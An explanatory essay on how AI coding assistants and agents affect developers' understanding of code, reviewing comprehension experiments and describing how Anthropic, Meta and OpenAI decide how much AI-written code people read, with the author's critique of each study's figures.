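Each participant received three small problems, each requiring a single Java method. One method removes the line break at the end of a text, another converts percentages to grades, and the third calculates invoices from the type of customer and the size of the order. Participants solved one problem alone and one with the chatbot, and only read the description of the remaining one. In this crossover design, everyone works under every condition, so a gifted programmer raises the results of all three. The researchers also varied which problem went with which condition, and in what order, so that an easy problem would not favour one condition.

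Participants did not know that a test of understanding would follow, because the researchers feared that they would otherwise study their code unusually closely. Both of their programs had to pass the researchers' tests. The experimenter then planted errors, known as mutations, by hand. Each of the participant's two programs received four, and a ready-made solution to the remaining problem received five. An invented line from an invoice calculator shows what such an error looks like:

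```java
if (orderAmount >= 100) discount = 10;   // original
if (orderAmount >= 101) discount = 10;   // with a planted error
```

If order amounts are whole numbers, the second line is wrong only for an order of exactly 100. Other mutations swapped a plus for a minus or reversed a condition. The code always compiled, and participants could not run it or ask an AI, so they had to find the errors by reading the code with the help of the problem description.

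| | Self-written | Generated | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Average length of search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated seconds per error found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

The estimates in the last row come from a statistical model that adjusts for the problem, the order, and the participant's experience and skill. The model also gives less weight to a few very slow searches, so its estimates are lower than the plain averages of 37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds. One sentence in the paper states that participants took "268% longer" with self-written code than with unfamiliar code, but the estimates show that an error in unfamiliar code took about 2.7 times as long to find as one in self-written code.

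Participants needed about 22% less time per error in their own code than in generated code (95% confidence interval 1% to 38%), and about 52% less in generated code than in unfamiliar code (40% to 62%). The evidence that people know generated code less well than their own is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they know it better than unfamiliar code.

### Why generated code falls between the other two

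People who program with a chatbot still have to understand the problem, write prompts, judge the answers and fit the code into the program. These participants had to do quite a lot of this because their chatbot was weak. It ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model, with reasoning turned off for speed. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grading problem, it failed on the first attempt in all ten trials. As in the website experiment, a stronger model could have changed the result in either direction.

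Participants who wrote the code themselves could also remember it. For each error they found, participants reported whether they had recognised it from memory. On average, they had recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code this way, and 34% of those in generated code. Applying these averages to the 124 errors found in self-written code and the 112 in generated code gives roughly 74 and 38 remembered errors. Participants found the remaining errors, about 50 in self-written code and 74 in generated code, in some other way, presumably by working out what the code did. The advantage of self-written code therefore seems to come mostly from a fresh memory of the text, which would probably fade within weeks.

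Oertel and colleagues concede that they may have measured recall as much as comprehension, but note that participants who rated their own understanding higher found errors faster. Each extra point on a five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per error. However, memory also helps in this search in a way that it does not in ordinary debugging. A planted error changes code that the participant has already seen working, whereas a chatbot's own mistake is there from the start, so remembering the original would not expose it.

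It is also unclear why participants searched generated code faster than unfamiliar code. They had spent a quarter of an hour on average solving the problem with the chatbot, but had only read the description of the problem that the unfamiliar code solved. They may have been faster with generated code because they knew the problem better, whether or not they knew the code. The researchers could have separated the effects of knowing the problem and knowing the code by having people solve a problem and then search someone else's solution to it.

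Eight participants blamed the generated code itself, which they found too complex, full of functions they did not know, or unlike what they would have written. One participant said that human code was easier to follow and gave the unfamiliar program as an example, though an AI had written that too. A larger experiment also gives reason to doubt this explanation. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), developers extended a Java web application with or without AI, and other developers then changed the results without AI. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professionals. The second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the first had used AI. If AI-assisted code is no harder for a newcomer to change, the difficulty more likely comes from what the developer who used AI failed to learn. However, Borg and colleagues collected their data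 in late 2024, before coding agents were common.

### How long the saved time lasts

Writing a program took participants 24 minutes 41 seconds on average without the chatbot and 14 minutes 31 seconds with it. This saved about ten minutes, but the later search for errors took 30 seconds longer. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, it would take about 20 such searches to lose the 610 seconds saved. A developer who expects to debug a small program two or three times would still save about nine minutes.

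This calculation leaves out the errors that participants missed. Over 35 searches, they found 12 fewer errors in generated code than in their own, or about one fewer for every three searches. If each missed error later takes up half an hour, a search of generated code adds about ten minutes on average, on top of the 30 seconds, and the first search uses up all the time gained. The value of the saved time depends far more on how long a missed error takes to deal with than on the speed of the search.

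The two figures may not apply to large systems. Participants in the experiment had the faulty method on screen, could assume that it contained errors, and had a written description of what it should do. A developer who maintains a large system often has to find out first which of several hundred files contains the fault and what the code was meant to do. Three participants who noticed little difference between the two kinds of code expected to see a difference in bigger programs. On the other hand, a developer who writes code by hand remembers only a small part of a large system, and an agent can help with the search.

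### Heavy reliance, and how participants coped

In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues examined how participants had used the chatbot. They measured reliance by the share of lines in the finished program that came from the chatbot's answers, and lack of engagement by how much of the problem description participants had copied into their prompts. Both were associated with slower searches for errors, and participants who scored high on both were slower than the sum of the two effects would predict. People who rated themselves as more proficient with AI tools were also slower. Like the website students, participants chose these habits themselves, and finding a problem difficult may have led some to copy more.

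Participants did not use the time they saved to check the generated code more thoroughly. Screen recordings showed no clear difference in how they tested the two programs, and ten participants admitted to only skimming the generated one. One described the procedure as "tests pass, zap, done". Before the search for errors, 18 of 33 participants rated their understanding of both programs the same, and 12 rated their understanding of their own code higher. After the search, once the researchers had revealed the study's purpose, all participants agreed that they generally understand generated code less well.

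They dealt with this in several ways in their usual work. Eleven were comfortable giving AI tasks that are unimportant, simple or easy to check, and were more willing to accept understanding less of the result. Seven asked for smaller pieces of code at a time, six spent longer studying the generated code, and six had an AI explain code to them. Seven didn't use AI in hobby projects or when they wanted to learn something new. The experiment did not test any of these strategies. The most common one requires developers to predict which code they will later need to understand, and Oertel and colleagues warn that this may not be obvious.

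### Changing a codebase that someone else wrote

Professional developers spend much of their time on existing code, and studies of such work have found less difference between people with and without AI. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added one feature to a 3,818-line web application for sports data without AI, and then another with GitHub Copilot. With Copilot they passed 7.2 of 13 tests on average, up from 4.2. Their comprehension scores were 48% with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The questions were about the existing code, such as which files a new error message would affect or what removing a certain block would do.

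Every student worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when the second round began. This familiarity should have raised the scores with Copilot, unless tiredness cancelled out the benefit, and it may have hidden a drop caused by Copilot.

Qiao and colleagues then compared students who scored higher and lower on understanding the code. The eight higher scorers looked back at the code after making a change an average of 10.8 times each, compared with 2.3 times for the seven lower scorers. The lower scorers spent 24% of their time viewing Copilot's answers, and the higher scorers 8%. Perhaps people learn more from looking at a change within the surrounding code than from reading the assistant's account of it. But the researchers acknowledge that more able students may both check more and understand more.

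In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 students the bigger task of adding user registration to an online shop with 247 files, which meant changing at least five. Eleven students had ChatGPT and ten had only ordinary web resources. Afterwards, all of them sketched the architecture and answered questions about details of the code. Average scores were 0.59 out of 1 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without.

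The researchers, including Storey, argue that these averages hide large differences in how much people rely on AI. They sorted the students into three types. Eight "AI-steered" students, who depended on AI to understand the system or plan the change, scored 0.36. Ten "understanding-gated" students, who formed their own picture and plan but struggled to write the code, scored 0.76. Three "self-sufficient" students, who could do everything themselves, scored 0.73. The first type's low score is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the comprehension results to assign the types. Three of the eight students in that group did not have ChatGPT during the task.

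A second task, adding a login without outside help, tells us more about what understanding is good for. All three self-sufficient students completed it and nobody else did. The understanding-gated students could draw the system correctly but got stuck on things like the details of the database library. Knowing the architecture was not enough to make the change by hand, although it might have been enough to direct an agent. *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe* (2026) reports a similar result from only ten people. Two developers with middling comprehension completed a change using AI, while all three with middling comprehension and no AI failed.

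### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from whose code the researchers asked about. Oertel and colleagues tested people on programs they had just produced, as did Balepur and colleagues, and both found a loss. In the existing codebases, even students who worked without AI wrote only a small fraction of the code. Most of the questions covered the rest, and the students could not have learned much about it from writing their own part.

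The studies of existing code were also too small to rule out a loss. The true score with ChatGPT could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 percentage points lower to 20 points higher than without it, given the averages and spreads that Alakmeh and colleagues report. Oertel and colleagues only just detected the difference between self-written and generated code with 35 people who each worked under both conditions, so a study half that size would probably have missed it.

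The type of question matters too. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 69 students, researchers and professionals completed one programming task with AI and one without, then answered questions about their own code. The median participant answered 87.5% correctly with AI and 100% without. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, a newsletter summary of the study, the loss was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why the participant had implemented something a certain way. Explaining such choices is the second of Naur's abilities, which neither a search for planted errors nor a multiple-choice test about files and functions measures directly.

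### Experienced developers with a coding agent

These experiments mostly used chatbots and students. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten professional web developers using Copilot as a coding agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. The developers had up to two and a quarter hours to add a tournament planner to a golf application of about 67,000 lines. They then explained their process and how their solution worked. Three AI models graded the explanations, partly by comparing them with the code each developer had submitted.

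Working code and understanding went together for eight of the ten developers. Of the other two, one passed 112 of 136 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for the explanations, while the other passed only 31 tests but scored 10. The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the agent reduced anyone's understanding. The explanations also covered only the first two of six tasks.

Four developers did well on both measures, passing 104.5 tests and scoring 10.8 points on average, although they had source code open for just 1.5% of the session. They spent about a quarter of the session watching the agent read files, edit them and run commands, and they checked the running application more than the others did. Four who did less well on both measures scored 8.5 points on average. They had source code open for 7.7% of the session, a higher share mainly because of one person, and spent 11% of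 it watching the agent. With so few people, these differences are only suggestive. Developers may also read code while watching an agent edit, which the researchers did not count as viewing code.

Developers who asked the agent to check its own work did not necessarily check it themselves. The developer who scored 0 asked for such checks in nearly 30% of prompts, but rarely reviewed the agent's changes and told the interviewer, "I didn't really look at any files."

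## How Anthropic and Meta decide which changes a person reads

The developers in these experiments decided for themselves how much of the agent's code to read. Anthropic and Meta, which both rely heavily on coding agents, have described how they handle that decision. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads nearly every change, and the person who approves the merge chooses how closely to look. At Meta, software sorts changes by risk and merges some without a person reading them.

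### Review at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code it merged. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the number of lines directly affects how long the code takes to read. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would need about eight hours a day to read the same share of them as closely.

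Human review became a bottleneck, so Anthropic built an automated reviewer, which it describes in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the suspected bugs to weed out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The engineer gets a summary and comments on particular lines. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs customers $15 to $25. According to the product's documentation, *Code Review*, the findings neither approve nor block a change, so a person still has to decide.

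In one case, an engineer changed a single line of a live service's code, the sort of edit that usually gets a quick approval. The automated reviewer flagged that the change would break authentication, which checks who is asking for access. The engineer fixed the problem before merging and said afterwards that they would not have caught it themselves. Anthropic reports that the reviewer produces findings on 31% of changes under 50 lines and 84% of those over 1,000 lines.

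Anthropic, which sells both the automated reviewer and the agent that writes the code, reports two other figures that are harder to interpret. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this apparently includes the automated reviewer's own comments, so it does not show that people read more. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. That is impressive if they check each one, but findings also go unmarked when engineers ignore doubtful warnings or accept them without thinking.

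Osmani, an Anthropic insider who helps build a coding tool, confirms that people there don't carefully read every line. Approvers consider whether a change touches a sensitive part of the system and whether the available tools can check it well enough. To answer, they need some idea of what the change could affect. None of these accounts covers how often approvers read a change in full.

### The bugs behind past incidents

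Anthropic also looked back at past failures of claude.ai, its chat service. It estimated that the automated reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs responsible from reaching users if it had read every change. Osmani points out that careful people had looked directly at the changes and missed most of the bugs. He guesses that code that fails in production often looks fine in the diff.

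The analysis covered only bugs that the existing checks had missed, so it supports adding an automated reviewer but gives little support for removing human readers. Suppose engineers catch 90 of every 100 serious bugs and the automated reviewer finds three of the ten they miss. If people keep reading as before, the total rises to 93. If they stop, the total depends on how many of the other 90 the automated reviewer would find, which the analysis did not cover.

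Anthropic does not say how many incidents there were, or how many false alarms engineers would have had to check. About two-thirds of the bugs would still have reached users. Some of these may have depended on heavy traffic or the state of another service, which neither a person nor an AI model could see in the diff. When such a bug appears, somebody has to work out what the system is doing.

### What Anthropic's staff say

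Anthropic quotes one employee who described days "where everything breaks and I don't understand why", when they realised they had lost track of what they had been doing. When everything worked, the same person felt that nothing they did mattered. Another employee missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, because each favour created a little awareness of each other's work. These remarks come from internal discussions and do not show how common such feelings are.

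Anthropic (2025) gives a broader but older picture. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. They worked with it step by step and checked its output, especially when mistakes would be serious. Many also used it to learn about code they had not written, and 42% asked it every day to explain parts of the codebase.

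Some interviewees worried about what they no longer learned by accident. One explained that people who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the bug and build a model of the system in the process, whereas Claude goes straight to the problem. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", since people need coding skills to supervise Claude and may lose those skills by using it. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators. Some engineers had come up with something like her remedy and occasionally solved a problem without Claude even when they knew it could do the job. Others were relaxed, including one who admitted that their skills were fading but expected them to come back if needed.

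The answers were not anonymous, and keen users of Claude may have been more likely to volunteer. The survey also took place nine months before Anthropic reported the 80% figure, when models were much weaker, so people probably delegate more now. The worry about incidental learning has presumably become more pressing, but Anthropic has not published a test of how well its engineers know their systems.

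### How Meta sorts changes by risk

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar increase in code. Over a year, significant lines per change merged by a person grew by 105.9%, and changes per developer per month grew by 51%. The researchers attribute over 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. Together, the two increases suggest that each developer produced roughly three times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

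Meta's response was RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, which sends changes through a series of checks:

1. **Source.** RADAR first determines whether a person or a program submitted the change. A fixed script that makes the same mechanical edit in many places needs approval only once, for the script as a whole. Changes that AI generates go through the later checks one by one. Many come from RACER, an agent that works from prepared prompts for jobs such as deleting unused code. Each prompt must have a clean 60-day record, with no production incidents (failures in live services) and few changes that people rejected or reversed.
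2. **Fixed rules.** Some code always goes to a person, including open-source code and code that falls under US financial reporting law.
3. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. By default, changes from RACER's most trusted prompts can continue if they are among the safest 50%, those from other AI sources if they are among the safest 20%, and those from people only if they are among the safest 5%. Departments can set their own limits.
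4. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each edit into a safe category, such as adding comments or tests, or a risky one, such as a logic error or a substantial structural change. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that everything is safe. A single sign of risk sends the change to a human reviewer.
5. **Merge.** An AI-generated change that passes is merged after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A developer whose own change passes can merge it at once and have a colleague review it later. A stricter check can waive even the later review, but the developer is always free to wait for a human reviewer.

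If RACER deletes an unused function, for example, the change may reach the live service without anyone reading it. If the language model flags a possible call to the function elsewhere in the code, a person has to review the change. Agent-written code that a developer submits under their own name probably goes through the route for human-written changes, since Adams and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have helped write changes in that group.

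RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. RADAR-reviewed changes were reversed at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. The paper reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, takes this to mean 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70%.

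Much of the low incident rate must come from the sorting, so it doesn't prove that software reviews better than people. Adams and colleagues describe a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Out of 10,000 changes, ten of which cause incidents, it would flag 1,000, including six of the ten. The other 9,000 would include four, so their incident rate would be about a fourteenth of the rate among the flagged changes, even if nobody reviewed anything. A fairer test would have assigned similar low-risk changes at random to RADAR or to a person, but Meta did not do this. Its experts did examine the incidents, and an awkwardly worded footnote seems to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

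Meta also loosened one of its risk thresholds so that the safest 50% of changes could pass, up from the safest 25%. The researchers say safety remained stable, but they don't give separate incident rates for before and after.

None of these results measures whether Meta's developers still understand the code. The risk score predicts incidents, but a change that is very unlikely to cause one can still leave people with an outdated picture of the system. For example, refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, counts as safe, but a developer called out at night may then look for a function in its old file. Because RADAR sends substantial structural changes to people, a single unread change should not mislead anyone much, but hundreds of small ones might. Adams and colleagues recognise that review spreads knowledge, and say that an analysis of this effect favours RADAR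 for now because the changes it handles are unlike those that people usually review. They publish no figures from the analysis and warn that the balance may shift as automation expands.

### The cost of checking and the cost of undoing

Meta has a risk model and years of incident records to train it on. Most teams have neither and need a simpler rule. Osmani expects people in every industry to stop reading most code line by line once they have other reasons to trust it. He argues that how soon this happens on a team depends on how hard it is to check work nobody has read, and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss. A team can use the same two factors to decide how closely to read a single change.

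If an agent rearranges the catering website's menu page into two columns, reading the code would add little. The developer can check the layout by opening the page on a phone and a laptop. If it turns out to be broken in some older browser, restoring the previous version solves the problem in minutes.

Now the agent changes the site's payment code to retry when the card company does not reply within ten seconds. The change works in an ordinary test, but if the first payment went through and only the reply got lost, the customer pays twice. To discover this, the developer has to think of that situation and simulate it. Restoring the old code would prevent further double charges, but someone would still have to find and refund the affected customers. A person who knows the payment system should read every line of this change and ask how the card company will recognise a repeated request.

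Some changes are easy to test but hard to reverse. A script that deletes old orders can be tried on a copy of the database, but once it runs on the real one, it can't be reversed without a backup. A simple label like "display change" can also mislead. If the new menu page leaves out sales tax, customers will order at the wrong price and the business will have to issue refunds. Whoever sorts the changes needs to understand the business well enough to notice these risks.

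Judging each change by how hard it is to check and undo also leaves out the slow loss of understanding. A hundred layout changes may each be easy to check and undo, and still leave nobody who knows how the page is built. An earlier essay, *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), gave a broader list of factors: how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will be in use, and how many people need to understand it. By that list, a long-lived page that several people maintain deserves some human reading even when each change is harmless.

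Many teams seem to have stopped reading changes without any rule for which ones to skip. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software to engineering teams. As teams adopted more AI, merges with no review rose by 31.3%. He believes that nobody chose this and that reviewers could not keep up, but he warns that Faros has a commercial interest in the problem.

### Houck and Laycock on what review is for

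Brian Houck, who works at the developer research company DX, fears that companies will automate review as if its only purpose were finding defects. Like the 2013 Microsoft study, he stresses that review also spreads knowledge. It gives teams a sense of shared ownership and lets junior engineers see how experienced ones think. He wants AI to catch security problems and flag risky changes so that people can spend their time on judgement. He also blames teams for part of the overload. Researchers had long advised teams to keep changes small and explain the reasons for them, but in a 2016 Microsoft survey of 911 developers, only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description.

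Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, debated him on a panel and published a reply, *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026). She shares his aims but asks why a team should wait until the code is finished to pursue them. She argues that two people who program together learn more from each other than one learns from reading the other's finished work. She recommends that teams discuss alternatives at a whiteboard before anyone instructs an agent, and turn important design constraints into automatic checks. She thinks engineers need to "understand systems, not diffs", and would keep human review for exceptions, such as a fundamental change to the architecture, a security boundary, or a change that the team feels unsure about.

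Laycock is probably right that compulsory review is a weak defence against cognitive debt, because someone can approve a diff without learning anything from it. But the team can't learn what the agent did from a conversation held before the work started. Two developers may agree that the catering site should have a single mailing routine, and the agent may still write a second one. An automatic check would catch the duplicate only if the developers had thought to write that check. Her alternative also takes up a second developer's time throughout the work, while a reviewer comes in only at the end.

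Neither Houck nor Laycock cites a comparison between teams that share knowledge through review and teams that share it earlier. They disagree less than their titles suggest, since both want experienced people to look at high-risk changes. They differ on routine changes. Houck would not automate the review of these without asking what the team would stop learning, while Laycock would let them through if the team had designed the system together.

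### What reviewers say they understand

In most companies, people still review the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. While 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Asked how well they understood AI-generated code, 58% said they grasped the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

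These answers support Laycock's doubts about review as a habit, but they also suggest that reading selectively is risky. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the architecture and how far a failure would spread. 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look, which a rule like Osmani's requires them to know. 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote.

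CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers conclude that human reviewers are overwhelmed. Its chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes are released without human review, and that changes to payment logic should go to an engineer responsible for that area. The survey measured confidence rather than knowledge, and someone who is not "very confident" may still be fairly confident. But the students in the website experiment judged their own understanding reasonably well, so the survey answers are some evidence of what developers understand.

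Respondents also disagreed about who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of those surveyed, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs do not measure code review at all. Organisations without these measurements would find it hard to tell whether reading less had harmed them.

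## OpenAI's million-line product with machine-enforced architecture

People at Anthropic and Meta still review changes that seem risky, but a small team at OpenAI made human review optional for every change and relied on automatic checks to keep the code orderly. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the project after five months. The "harness" is everything the team built around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, including its instructions, tools and tests.

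The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and banned hand-written code. Codex wrote the product, a desktop application, along with its tests and documentation. By February 2026, the repository contained about a million lines from roughly 1,500 pull requests, and the team had grown from three engineers to seven. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

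The team could hardly have reviewed all this line by line. At 400 lines an hour, reading a million lines once takes 2,500 hours, nearly all the working time of three engineers over five months. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a summary of an interview with Lopopolo, each engineer's output had risen to 70 pull requests a week by June. Tessl gives the earlier rate as 3.5 a week, but Lopopolo's own post gives 3.5 a day, so output probably rose about fourfold rather than twentyfold.

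### How much people read

An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the code, reviews it, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they raise no more objections. Codex often merges the change itself.

The team gave up compulsory review because, once a third engineer joined, pull requests arrived faster than reviewers could handle them. In a London talk, also called *Harness Engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), Lopopolo explained that changes left waiting for review conflicted with each other. The engineers grouped their usual review comments by role, such as front-end architect or reliability engineer, and set up an automated reviewer for each. At first Codex acted on every comment, and some changes got stuck in repeated revision. The team then told the reviewers to favour merging and allowed Codex to reject or postpone their suggestions.

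Later accounts differ on how much people still read. Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an April 2026 interview, has "0% human review" in its title. But in the interview, Lopopolo said that most human review now happens after the merge, and that he reads a "representative sample" of the code to see where the agents are struggling. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a second-hand summary, also reports no human code review, but adds that people check complex plans and interface definitions before the merge.

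In *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, Lopopolo's colleagues Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) describe Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open task on a project board. People review the results, and a product manager or designer who requests a feature gets a video of it working. Engineers still work directly with Codex on ambiguous problems. The team apparently reads little code and judges most changes by their behaviour or structure, but none of these accounts gives the share of changes that a person reads.

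Skipping review was less risky here than it would be for many products, because a merged change does not reach users until a person has prepared a release and approved a short test of the application. Lopopolo argues that corrections take little effort in this setting and that waiting delays a lot of work, but concedes that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with a low output.

### Six layers and a structural test

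The product consists of business domains, and each domain has the same six layers in a fixed order. Lopopolo names the layers without defining them, but the names are mostly conventional. If the catering website from earlier sections followed the same plan, its ordering domain might look like this:

1. **Types** define what an order is: a customer, a date and a list of dishes.
2. **Config** holds settings, such as the 48 hours' notice that the kitchen needs.
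3. **Repo**, short for repository, saves orders in the database and retrieves them.
4. **Service** applies the business rules, such as rejecting an order that comes too late.
5. **Runtime** starts these parts and keeps them running.
6. **UI**, the user interface, is the order form that customers see.

Code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Lopopolo calls this depending "forward", which presumably means a layer may use the ones before it in the list. For example, the order form may call the rule about notice, but not the reverse.

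Many domains also need shared services, such as login, usage measurement and switches that turn features on or off. Code can reach these only through a single interface called Providers. On the catering site, the ordering code would get the customer's identity through Providers, never directly from the login module. The owner could then replace the login system without changing the ordering code.

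Structural tests enforce these rules. They examine the source code without running it and fail if one part depends on another in a way the rules forbid. The team also uses linters, programs that scan code for unwanted patterns. For example, they limit the length of files.

In *Harness Engineering* (2026), a response on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, the Thoughtworks engineer Böckeler found some of OpenAI's rules hard to picture without concrete examples. She later published an example of her own in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), from a dashboard that she built with agents. Her rule stops the code that connects to outside services from using the layer above it. A similar rule for the catering site would work as follows.

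Suppose the owner asks an agent to tell customers the earliest date for which they can order. The agent adds this to the service code that enforces the 48 hours' notice. To display the date neatly, it borrows a function from the order form:

```typescript
// orders/service/checkNotice.ts
import { formatDate } from "../ui/orderForm";
```

The feature works, and all the ordinary tests pass. The structural test then goes through every import in the codebase and works out from the folder names which layers it connects. Here a file in the fourth layer uses one in the sixth, so the test fails with a message like this:

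```text
ERROR service-must-not-use-ui
orders/service/checkNotice.ts imports orders/ui/orderForm.ts
Layers: Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime, UI.
A layer may use only the layers before it.
Fix: return the date as data and let the UI format it.
```

The agent reads the message, changes the service to return a plain date, and moves the date formatting to the form. The test now passes, although the owner has not read any of the code. If the business later takes orders by text message, the new code can use the notice rule without loading a web form.

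OpenAI's team also writes its error messages as instructions to the agent. Böckeler does the same, and reports that her agent broke the rules a handful of times and then corrected itself. She had to add another rule to stop it from creating folders outside the planned structure, where the other rules would not have applied.

Lopopolo admits that most companies would put off such a strict architecture until they had hundreds of engineers. His team had divided the code into about 500 packages by the time of the Latent Space interview, and in London he gave the number as 750. He considers this excessive for seven people, but reasonable if each of them does the work of 10 to 50.

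### Documentation for agents

Codex can use only the information it can access while it works. If the engineers agree on a design in a chat, Codex can't use it unless someone records it in the repository. The team therefore keeps its knowledge in the repository as version-controlled text files.

The team first tried one large instruction file, but it failed. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the file left less room for the task and the code. So many rules were marked as important that Codex could not distinguish the ones that mattered. The rules went out of date, and people stopped maintaining them. The team also could not easily automate checks that each part of the file was current.

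The file is now about 100 lines long and serves as a table of contents. It points to more detailed pages, which Codex opens when it needs them:

- **Design documents** explain how the system works. An index records whether anyone has verified them, and a page of core beliefs covers matters such as who the customers are and what the team wants to achieve in the next 12 months.
- **Plans** for complex tasks include a record of progress and a log of decisions. The team keeps them after the work is finished, next to a list of known technical debt.
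- **A quality page** grades every domain and layer and keeps track of the gaps.

Automatic checks confirm that the pages are up to date, correctly structured and linked to each other. An agent also regularly looks for pages that no longer match the code's behavior and opens pull requests to correct them.

Lopopolo gave Latent Space an example of how a page grows. When the application fails because a network request has no time limit, he asks Codex to add one and to write in the reliability page that all network requests must have one. The automated reviewers check later changes against that page.

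The decision logs could prevent much of what Storey calls intent debt if they contain the team's real reasons. But Codex writes the documentation too, and Storey warned against leaving such records to AI. A log could give a plausible reason that nobody on the team considered. The automatic checks would not catch this, since the page might be well linked and match the code. A person would have to read the log, but Lopopolo said in London that he mostly doesn't read the plans agents write. He added that teams that do use plans should have someone review every line before work starts, because an unread plan may contain instructions that nobody wants.

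### The Friday clean-up and its replacement

Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including the bad ones, so poor code spreads. The engineers used to spend every Friday, 20% of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". In London, Lopopolo said they gathered the problems they had noticed during the week and looked for ways to stop each kind from recurring. There was soon too much code for this to work.

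The team then wrote down "golden principles", such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones for the same job, and checking the format of incoming data instead of guessing at it. Codex now scans the code regularly for violations, updates the quality grades and proposes small repairs. According to Tessl, a person gives each proposal a thumbs up or down, and later scans take these verdicts into account. Lopopolo writes that most repairs take people under a minute to review and then merge automatically.

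This probably keeps the code tidier than a weekly session could. However, the engineers may have learned a lot about their system on those Fridays, when they had to study code that had gone wrong and agree on why. That takes much more thought than quickly judging a finished repair. For a team of three, the clean-up amounted to three person-days of such study a week.

### What the engineers know

Lopopolo reports no measure of how well the engineers understand the product. He writes that they made the repository legible to Codex first, and that they accept code that is correct, maintainable and clear to later agents, even if people would have written it differently.

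Lopopolo told Latent Space that he had very often lost track of the actual state of the code. A colleague once replaced the tool Codex uses to operate the application, and Lopopolo did not notice for about three weeks. He told Tessl that he found this shocking, but in London he called it "totally fine", because Codex had continued to work. By Tavantzis and colleagues' definition, his ignorance was not cognitive debt as long as his work did not require the knowledge. It would have become debt if the tool had failed and Codex could not repair it.

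The team holds a 45-minute meeting every day, largely so that people can tell each other how the system has changed. With seven engineers, that takes more than five person-hours a day. Laycock recommended that teams share knowledge through conversation rather than review, and this team in effect does so, though its members can pass on only what they have noticed themselves.

When early users had performance problems, the engineer on call spent an afternoon working with Codex on a tool that displayed a recording of the application's activity. Lopopolo considers this a mistake because Codex could have found the cause from the raw recording file in about five minutes. He is probably right about the time, but an engineer who studies such a recording also learns where the application is slow and gets the kind of practice that Bainbridge thought supervisors needed.

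New engineers became productive within two weeks, and ZenML reports that each later hire raised the number of pull requests by 5% to 15% in that time. Lopopolo attributes this to Codex already following the whole team's accumulated rules. These figures suggest that a newcomer can direct Codex in this repository before knowing it well, but they aren't evidence that newcomers came to understand the system quickly.

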